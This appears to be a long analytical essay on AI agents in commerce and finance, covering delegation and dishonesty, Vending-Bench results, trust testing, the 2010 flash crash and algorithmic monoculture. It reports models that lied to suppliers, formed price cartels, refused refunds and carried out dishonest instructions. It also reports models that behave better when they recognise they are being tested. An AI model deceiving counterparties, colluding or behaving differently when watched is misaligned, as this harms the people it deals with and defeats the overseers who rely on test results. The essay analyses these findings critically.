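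Payment can weaken moral restraint. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at those centres, with no similar rise at the other four. Lateness stayed high after the fine was dropped 12 weeks later.

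One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not rely on guilt. Parents may have feared a worse penalty, such as losing their place, until they learned from the fine how mild the consequences were. A much larger fine would probably have reduced lateness under either explanation.

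Joseph Henrich led a project that ran the ultimatum game in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and showed how much restraint varies between them. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any amount, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer almost nothing.

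No society behaved that way. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose whalers hunt in large crews and share the catch by detailed rules. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more and where they gained more from working with people outside the family. Those two factors accounted for about two thirds of the variation between societies.

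### Whether commerce makes people honest

Henrich's results fit an older view that trade builds trust. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce softens manners and cures prejudice. Smith told his students in the 1760s that the Dutch were the most commercial people in Europe and the most faithful to their word. He explained that a merchant who makes 20 contracts a day loses more by looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating.

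Smith's explanation of why Dutch merchants kept their word relies on reputation, so it covers only conduct that other merchants can see. The fifteen societies studied are too few to show whether trade made people fairer or fair people found it easier to trade. Montesquieu also worried that in purely commercial countries people put a price on every kindness. Both effects are possible, since regular trade may teach people to treat strangers fairly while a price on a particular favour removes the sense of obligation behind it.

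### What the supports become when agents trade

AI agents can acquire restraint without an upbringing, because a developer can train a model to be honest. If the training works, every copy behaves well even when nobody is watching, which would be a large improvement on human traders. But one faulty update can remove the restraint from every copy at once. The developer also has to decide whether the model should be honest only with its principal, who pays for the agent, or also with the people it deals with, who usually do not.

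People may also feel less restraint towards machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews experiments in which people often cooperated less with a partner they knew was artificial. In earlier work cited in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Cohn and colleagues found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person.

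Reputation could work well for agents, since software can record every transaction. The World Economic Forum's *Trust is the new currency in the AI agent economy* (2025) predicts that agents will judge one another by performance history and reputational data. But a reputation restrains only an agent that can't easily start again under another name. In 2006 Paul Resnick and colleagues reported an experiment in which an established eBay seller sold matching postcards under his own name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when he used his own name. Losing that premium is a real penalty for a seller who plans to stay, but it matters little to an agent that can gain more from a single fraud.

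Reputation records may also be unreliable. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models increasingly select the information people receive. A shopper who learns about sellers from her agent depends on its honesty both in reporting their reputations and in making the purchase.

Ties between buyers and sellers may suffer most, because they conflict with easy switching. The sellers Macaulay studied tolerated cancelled orders because they expected the customer to return. If a customer's agent reconsiders every supplier each night, a supplier has little reason to do the customer favours. Agents could preserve some ties by giving weight to past favours, but their principals would sometimes have to accept a slightly worse price.

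### Delegation and the principal's scruples

A principal who would never cheat in person may let an agent cheat for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in experiments with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the main task, people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them.

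Participants could instruct the machine by writing a rule for what it should report after each roll, choosing honest or dishonest examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| Through a machine, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a machine, with training examples | about half |
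| Through a machine, with a goal | 12–16% |

People requested more cheating the less precisely they had to describe it. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about it. Participants may also have taken the dial as a sign that cheating was acceptable, since the researchers offered profit as a goal. The sums were small and no identifiable person lost money, so the percentages may not apply to business.

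Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language for human or AI delegates. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than humans, but the AI models carried out fully dishonest requests roughly 60–95% of the time, compared with roughly 25–40% for human delegates. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating reduced the models' compliance but did not reliably end it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

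A human assistant's conscience protects outsiders even from a dishonest employer, and replacing the assistant with an obedient machine removes that protection. But human delegates are an imperfect safeguard. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, cited in the paper on the collective risk dilemma, principals tended to choose the human agents who would give the least to others.

Delegation does not always make people less cooperative. In the collective risk dilemma, a group will probably lose its money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation encouraged contributions, perhaps because people had to commit to a strategy in advance. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* measured how generous and cooperative people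 were toward a partner whose decision a language model made. They averaged 0.53 on an index of both when the partner had chosen to delegate and 0.55 when the model had taken over at random, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results do not contradict Köbis and colleagues, because neither game let people profit from a machine's lie.

Honest agents could also affect morals indirectly. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) argues that even if delegation changes nobody's preferences, moral AI changes how much people with different preferences earn, and therefore which preferences spread. For example, if no agent will lie for its owner, an honest owner no longer gains customers by being more honest than her rivals.

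### Agents told to make money

Businesses will often give agents the kind of goal that produced the most cheating in those experiments. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how an AI model behaves when given such a goal. The model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one year to make as much money as possible. It is told that only its final bank balance will count. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go bankrupt. In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

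Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true figure, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The balances below are averages from the single-agent test.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
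| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate deliveries; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |

Some of the lies were elaborate. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old supplier's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

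Human buyers bluff too, and nobody lost anything here because the suppliers were simulated. Refusing refunds and breaking promises are more serious signs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids, broke truces with rivals and ignored refunds. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July Arena game knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. An agent could therefore get a reputation for breaking truces during one game, but its rivals couldn't connect that reputation to the same model in the next.

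The results don't show that lying raises earnings. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most of any model in the table, while Opus 5.5 lied and earned the least. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 gave up the deception of earlier Claude models and performed worse. Both comparisons are weak evidence because the models also differ in skill.

An operator might choose a dishonest model just because it is cheap. A simulated year costs $810 in computing fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees cuts Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381, which is less than the ±$1,074 Andon Labs reports for Astra's average.

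Restraint can also change from one model release to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to deceptive bargaining less than two weeks after the company's report on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. OpenAI's models had looked better, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. In both cases, a business would have been wrong to trust the new model because of its predecessor's record.

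The simulation may exaggerate misconduct, because the instructions reward only money and the models have no reason to protect relationships beyond the end of the year. It may also hide misconduct, because newer models can recognize the test. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from a paper about the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and paid 40% more than other models for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon made $16,484. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result.

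Real customers would provide better evidence. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models start actual online businesses, but the 15 shops in its early standings had made only 12 sales between them, and all were losing money.

### Trust as something to specify and test

Lynne Kiesling, Brennan McDavid and David Chassin propose treating trust as an engineering requirement. On her blog Knowledge Problem, Kiesling defines trust as the condition under which a principal lets an agent act without being able to see or check everything the agent does. She argues that engineers should specify trust, design for it and test it, as they do for safety. Warranted trust would depend on how people instruct and override the agent, what it does when something fails, whether anyone can audit it, and who governs it. She adds that one failure can make people less willing to delegate to any agent.

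This proposal covers only half of what Smith and Arrow had in mind. Kiesling's definition concerns a principal's trust in her own agent. An agent that lies to suppliers to get her cheaper soda could satisfy it, so a specification also needs to cover the people on the other side of the deal. It might require the agent never to state a price it knows is false, to keep promises even when breaking them would be profitable, and to grant every refund a customer is owed.

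A low rate of cheating in tests would not be enough to show that AI agents meet this condition, because a model may cheat less when it can tell it is being tested. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1's test results are therefore a better guide to how it behaves elsewhere, even though it cheats more.

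A pass should therefore require both a low rate of misconduct and little difference between behavior in tests and in ordinary use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the second property evaluation invariance. Anthropic judged that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2's belief that it was being tested had shaped a substantive choice. cheema points out that the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

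The number of trials matters too. If an agent tells no lies in 300 independent test deals, a tester can be 95% confident that it lies in fewer than 1% of similar deals. At that rate, an agent that makes a million deals could still tell almost 10,000 lies. Showing that it lies less than once in 10,000 deals would take about 30,000 deals without a lie. Simulations make it practical to run that many, but they need to be realistic enough that the agent treats them like real deals, and auditors would still have to sample its real deals. Testers have to start the count again after each update to the model.

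## Speed of adjustment and the flash crash of 2010

Auditors can limit the damage from a bad agent only if they find the problem in time. Where software trades thousands of times a second, nobody can check each trade before the next one, so the market has to correct most mistakes without human help. Fast traders can do this well by buying what is too cheap and selling what is too expensive, but they can also overcorrect.

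### When corrections overshoot

Suppose a share is worth £100 but trades at £108. Ten agents notice, and each sells enough to close 5% of the gap. Together they close half of it, so the price falls to £104. They do the same after seeing each new price, so it falls to £102 and then to £101.

Now suppose price updates arrive more slowly, and each agent sells three times before it sees the effect of anyone's trades. All 30 sales respond to the old price of £108. Together they remove 150% of the gap, so the price falls to £96. If each agent sells five times between updates, the sales remove 250% of the gap and the price falls to £88.

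Let K be the share of the gap that all trades together remove between one price update and the next. Each round then multiplies the gap by 1 − K.

| Round | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5 | K = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £108 | £108 | £108 |
| 1 | £104 | £96 | £88 |
| 2 | £102 | £102 | £118 |
| 3 | £101 | £99 | £73 |
| 4 | £100.50 | £100.50 | £140.50 |

When K is 0.5, the gap halves every round. When K is 1.5, the price alternates between too high and too low, but the swings shrink. When K is 2.5, each swing is 50% larger than the last. The swings grow whenever K is above 2.

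The agents know the share's true value in all three cases, and each sale is small. In the last case, 50 of these sales took the price from £108 to £88. If the agents had instead sold one at a time, each seeing the latest price and closing 5% of the remaining gap, the same number of sales would have left the price at about £100.60.

In this model, acting faster does no harm if information arrives faster too. Agents that finish each round in a millisecond instead of a minute remove the error sooner. The danger comes when agents act many times before they can see the effects of their actions, or when more agents join and each still trades as if it were alone.

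Real traders may not know what a share is worth, and some sell because its price has fallen. That makes K negative, so the gap grows every round no matter how quickly prices update. Some investment funds have to trade this way. Suppose a fund promises its investors twice the daily return on shares. It has £100 million of their money, borrows another £100 million and holds £200 million of shares. If shares fall by 10%, its holding is worth £180 million and its investors' money has shrunk to £80 million. The fund should now hold twice that amount, or £160 million, so it has to sell £20 million of shares. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent volatility in South Korea as evidence that such selling can amplify a fall.

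### What happened on 6 May 2010

The best-studied failure of a fast market took place in the United States on 6 May 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered quickly to close 348 points down. According to Compliance Week, the regulators' preliminary inquiry found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, as some people had suspected.

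The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated the crash. Their staffs released their final findings, which are listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, on 30 September 2010.

Share prices had been falling all day because of fears about Greek government debt, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned.

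WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the seller could have sold the contracts as one block, asked a broker to manage the sale or managed it personally. It chose an algorithm that was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same company had made a similar sale some months earlier, using both staff and software that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

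The algorithm sold more when trading was heavy, on the mistaken assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% target means selling 1,800 in the next. If traders then resell the same contracts to one another until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though no new buyers want to hold any.

Something like this seems to have happened. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. These firms use software that buys and sells within fractions of a second, and they seldom hold anything for long. By 2:41 they held about 3,300 contracts, and they started to sell. Then they passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

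Most other buyers had left the market. The price of the E-mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m., then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then the remaining offers to buy came to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds because waiting orders would otherwise have moved the price too far at once. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price soon began to rise, although the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

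By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Traders who bought cheap futures sold the matching shares, and many firms' software stopped trading because prices had moved more than a preset amount, so staff had to work out whether the prices were real. With the usual buyers gone, some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted only because they had to quote something. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had cost about $40, sold for one cent, while some other shares sold for $100,000.

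Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 pm. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds met this test, and many came from ordinary investors. A sale at 55% below the 2:40 price would still stand.

### The dispute over causes

The regulators blamed the crash on a large, badly designed sale in a nervous market, and said the way other software responded made it worse. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the sale made up less than 9% of trading while it ran, and that more than half of it happened as prices were recovering.

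The first objection is weak, because contracts that traders pass back and forth inflate the total. A more informative count includes only investors who were reducing or increasing their holdings. By 2:45, those reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts and those increasing them had bought about 50,000, a shortfall of 30,000. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 by then, enough to account for the shortfall. CME's second objection is harder to answer. If the same algorithm could sell some 40,000 contracts while prices rose, the sale was dangerous only in combination with something else, such as the absence of buyers.

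In a 2017 *Journal of Finance* study, Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors examined records of individual E-mini trades from the day of the crash and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency trading accounts that bought and sold constantly while keeping their holdings small on all four days. These accounts did not change this pattern when prices fell. So the fastest traders neither started the crash nor suddenly abandoned the E-mini. They had never been willing to hold as much as investors were selling. Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC, so the study is not fully independent of the official account.

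A third explanation appeared in 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. If many sell orders appear just above the current price, others may expect a fall and sell first. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the orders. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May 2010 Sarao's program kept up to $200 million of such orders in the market, at times more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020.

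The plea establishes that he broke the law, but it doesn't show that he caused the crash. He switched his program off at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall, and he used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the orders in 2017 and thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing could have caused the crash.

These explanations are partly compatible, since Sarao may have made the market a little more fragile before the large sale put it under strain. An agency with access to every trade needed almost five months to produce an account that others still dispute, so regulators cannot expect to diagnose a fast failure while it is happening.

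### Did the market break or recover?

The crash supports a pessimistic view of automated markets. A market that nobody had designed as a whole stopped working within minutes, even though most of the programs did what their owners intended. The shock was a large sale, but investors had made two other single-day sales of that size in the previous year.

On the optimistic reading, the market recovered well from the shock. It returned almost to its earlier level in under half an hour, and no large bank failed. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3 pm sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

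The optimistic reading has better support, but only if it includes the rules. The exchange had built the five-second pause into its software in advance, and officials then cancelled the worst trades, which spared many small investors a heavy loss. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but one event can't prove it, because the price might have turned anyway. A pause doesn't change what a share is worth, but it gives buyers time to see the price and send orders before trading continues.

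Permanently slowing all trading would do some harm, because fast traders usually make markets better. The New York Stock Exchange introduced automatic price quotes in 2003 for different shares at different times. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this staggered start to separate the effect of computerized trading from other changes. They found that computerized trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares, which makes trading cheaper for everyone who trades them.

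A 2018 study by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders on average dampened sudden extreme price moves in a single share by trading against them, but tended to trade with the moves when several shares moved sharply at once. Evidence from ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to how these traders behave on days when several shares move sharply together, which matter most for stability.

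### Pauses, price bands and auctions

US stock exchanges already had circuit breakers in 2010, which were introduced in response to the 1987 crash and stop all share trading after a large fall. But they required a fall of at least 10%, and the Dow fell by about 9%. Under rules in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 pauses trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall pauses it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Late in the afternoon, only the 20% rule applies.

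Regulators also banned stub quotes and introduced price bands for individual shares. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* welcomed the idea of upper and lower limits as a way to keep real orders from being filled at stub quotes. For most of the day, the present US system prevents anyone from trading a large company's shares at more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If buyers and sellers can't find a price inside the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Under these rules, Accenture, at $40, could not have traded below $38 without a pause.

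A pause can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply as US markets opened, and the new rules halted trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders then struggled to value funds holding shares they couldn't price, so some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

People may also rush to sell before a trading halt stops them from doing so. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. Both took effect within the first half-hour of trading on 7 January, and regulators suspended the system that evening, after four trading days. The two thresholds were so close together that the first halt mostly served as a warning to sell before the market closed for the day.

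Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a different change in 2015, arguing that continuous trading wastes money on a race for speed. They studied a simple trade that makes money when the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index briefly differ in price. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical opportunity lasted fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the profit available from each hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily to capture the same profits before their rivals, in one case on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York.

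Suppose a dealer offers a share for £10, and news raises its value to £10.05. She tries to withdraw the offer while nine rivals try to buy it. All ten are equally fast, and the exchange handles one message at a time, so she has a 90% chance of losing 5p. To cover such losses, she has to charge everybody else more.

In their frequent batch auctions, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at the single price that balances supply and demand. The dealer now usually has time to change her offer before the auction. If she doesn't, her nine rivals must outbid one another for the share, which pushes the price to about £10.05, so she loses almost nothing. Being a ten-thousandth of a second faster helps a trader only when the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which is 0.1% of the time.

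Batch auctions can also prevent some overshooting. If each agent states how much it would sell at each price, the auction counts all these offers before anyone trades, so agents don't sell based on a price that their own sales have already changed. But auctions held every tenth of a second would not have stopped the flash crash. In the four and a half minutes before the pause, the algorithm would have sold in about 2,700 auctions, regardless of the price. Auctions are a better remedy for the race for speed than for a shortage of buyers, and they do not replace circuit breakers.

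Exchanges have also shown limited enthusiasm for frequent auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every few seconds for years, then moved to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges that sell faster connections have a financial reason to prefer continuous trading.

### Agents that reason

AI agents built on language models usually need seconds to make a decision, while high-frequency trading software reacts in millionths of a second. Unlike the algorithm of 2010, an agent that understands what it is doing might also notice that the price has collapsed and stop selling. In the experiments on asset bubbles, language models seldom produced a boom and crash.

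AI agents are more likely to speed up decisions that people now make slowly. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond. Runs have already become much faster. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Those customers had to hear the news, decide to act and log in. Agents that check every bank's condition each minute could start a run at three in the morning, when the bank's staff are asleep and it can't easily borrow or sell assets.

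*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech by the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, applies the idea of circuit breakers to such agents. Sarah Breeden warned that trading firms' cautious use of autonomous AI could change quickly. Regulators therefore have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and of building public policy aims into the agents' objectives.

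Breeden also doubted that a human could realistically stay in the loop for everything agents do. If a firm's agents make ten trades a second and a person needs 30 seconds to check one, the firm needs 300 people checking at all times. It would be more practical to send only unusual decisions to a human. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar recommendation that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. Such triggers work for a single large payment but less well for a crash made of thousands of small trades, none of which looks unusual, so the market as a whole still needs an automatic stop.

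It matters whether such a stop halts the market or only the agents. If a regulator switched off every agent that used a faulty model while everyone else kept trading, the market would lose buyers as well as sellers. Many firms' software withdrew in much the same way in 2010, which is how Accenture came to trade at a cent. Halting the market for everybody avoids this. But agents that can reason may see a halt coming and sell early, as people did in China, so regulators would need to test the trigger with the agents themselves. The Bank is already simulating markets of AI traders, mainly to study herding.

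The Bank's formal position is more cautious than the speech. In an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She reported that financial firms' use of agentic AI did not yet threaten the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for such threats, had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

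The committee's published record for November puts more weight on cyberattacks than on trading agents. It also describes an older kind of amplification, in which some hedge funds that had borrowed to invest sold their holdings when shares in AI companies fell sharply after the US midterm elections, deepening the fall. The effects on other markets were limited.

According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the November assessment added that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended. The committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, and it wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market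 stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

Business Quarter notes that some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. These restrictions could slow a run, but they also make it harder for customers to leave a bad bank on an ordinary day. A temporary limit that applied only when withdrawals were unusually fast would make leaving less difficult, but customers who saw the limit coming might rush to withdraw their money first.

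Matching safeguards to agents' authority is reasonable while so few agents trade on their own. But writing rules takes much longer than deploying agents. US regulators introduced the current price bands in April 2013, almost three years after the 2010 flash crash, which lasted less than half an hour.

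## Independent judgment and the effect of shared models

Markets, juries and forecasting groups work better when their members make different mistakes, because the mistakes then partly cancel out. AI agents could weaken this effect, because millions of them may run on a handful of models and make the same mistakes. For example, a pause in trading helps only if somebody uses it to reach a different conclusion. If every buyer's software has rejected a share for the same mistaken reason, nobody will buy it when the market reopens.

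### Why a crowd can beat its members

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a livestock show in Plymouth. About half were off by more than 3%, but the middle guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1% of the true weight of 1,198 pounds.

Suppose n people each make a guess. Every guess equals the truth plus an error that averages zero and has variance σ², which is the average squared error. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if one error gives no clue to the other, and 1 if the two always match. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², because there are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

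σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n = (1 − r)σ²/n + rσ².

The term (1 − r)σ²/n shrinks as the crowd grows, but rσ² stays the same however many people join. Independent guesses would have an average with variance σ²/n, so the crowd is only as good as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation r | 10 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
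| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If each guess typically misses by 100 pounds, the average of 1,000 independent guesses typically misses by about 3 pounds. If the errors in any two guesses have a correlation of 0.3, the average typically misses by about 55 pounds.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies the same idea to votes. If each juror is independently right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when language models make correlated errors, a group's error rate can approach a fixed limit above zero as the group grows.

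*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of 30 agents, all running the same model, on rough numerical estimates. Averaging a team's answers reduced the error by a median of only 1–2%, whereas averaging independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by 57–85%. The agents' answers varied almost independently, but they varied around a wrong value for each question, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all the agents share.

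### Three sources of correlation

Agents' errors can be correlated because the agents run on the same model, run on different models trained on similar data, or receive the same information. These causes require different remedies.

Suppose the error in an agent's estimate of a share's value has a variance of 100. Of this, 30 comes from the quirks of its model, 20 from training data that all models have in common, 20 from today's news, and 30 from chance.

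| Two agents have | Correlation | A very large crowd is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same news | 0.7 | 1.4 judges |
| Different models, same news | 0.4 | 2.5 judges |
| Different models, different news | 0.2 | 5 judges |

Having more suppliers makes agents' judgments more independent, but only up to a point. If three suppliers with one model each serve equal shares of the agents, two agents picked at random have a one in three chance of sharing a model. The average correlation between agents' judgments is then 0.5, so the whole population is worth two independent judges. With 20 equal suppliers, it would be worth 2.4. The market for shopping agents is closer to three suppliers than to 20, judging by Forter's count of agent orders. Spreading the agents across more suppliers would help a little, but they would still share training data and news.

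Agents can also lose independence by watching one another, as they did when cheating spread through Vaid's networks.

### When a better algorithm leaves both firms worse off

A population that relies on the same model or very similar ones is called a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. The usual worry is a rare disaster, such as a disease that kills the whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgments it replaces.

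Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. Ann would bring in £100,000 and the other two nothing, but neither firm knows this. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the applicant it ranks highest among those still available. Each firm's own recruiters rank Ann first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and third 25% of the time. The firms could instead share an algorithm that ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time.

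| Firm's expected gain | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Own recruiters** | £40,600 | £37,500 |
| **Algorithm** | £47,500 | £40,000 |

Each firm gains more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it. Each then expects £40,000, but each would have expected £40,600 if both had kept their recruiters.

The reason is the second firm's choice after the first firm misses Ann. If the second firm has its own recruiters, they judge the candidates independently and find her 62.5% of the time. If it uses the same algorithm, it takes the next name on the same faulty list, which is Ann only 50% of the time.

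Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm that hires second does better when its rival judges candidates less accurately.

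The loss is usually small. It is 1.5% in Ann's case, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks her first more than 62.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and another in which three firms each get 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. They also construct cases where the shared algorithm turns a positive total into a negative one, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the loss in their model and concludes that monoculture "is not that bad".

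*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared algorithm can be at least as accurate as many separate ones if it pools their information. An algorithm that averaged the views of both firms' recruiters would use more information than either firm has. The harm comes from discarding independent opinions, which firms often do when they replace their own staff with a purchased tool.

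Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by having 20 language models score real CVs and job descriptions. If 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants and choose independently, only 0.3% of applicants get no interview, compared with 75% if all the firms use the same model. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

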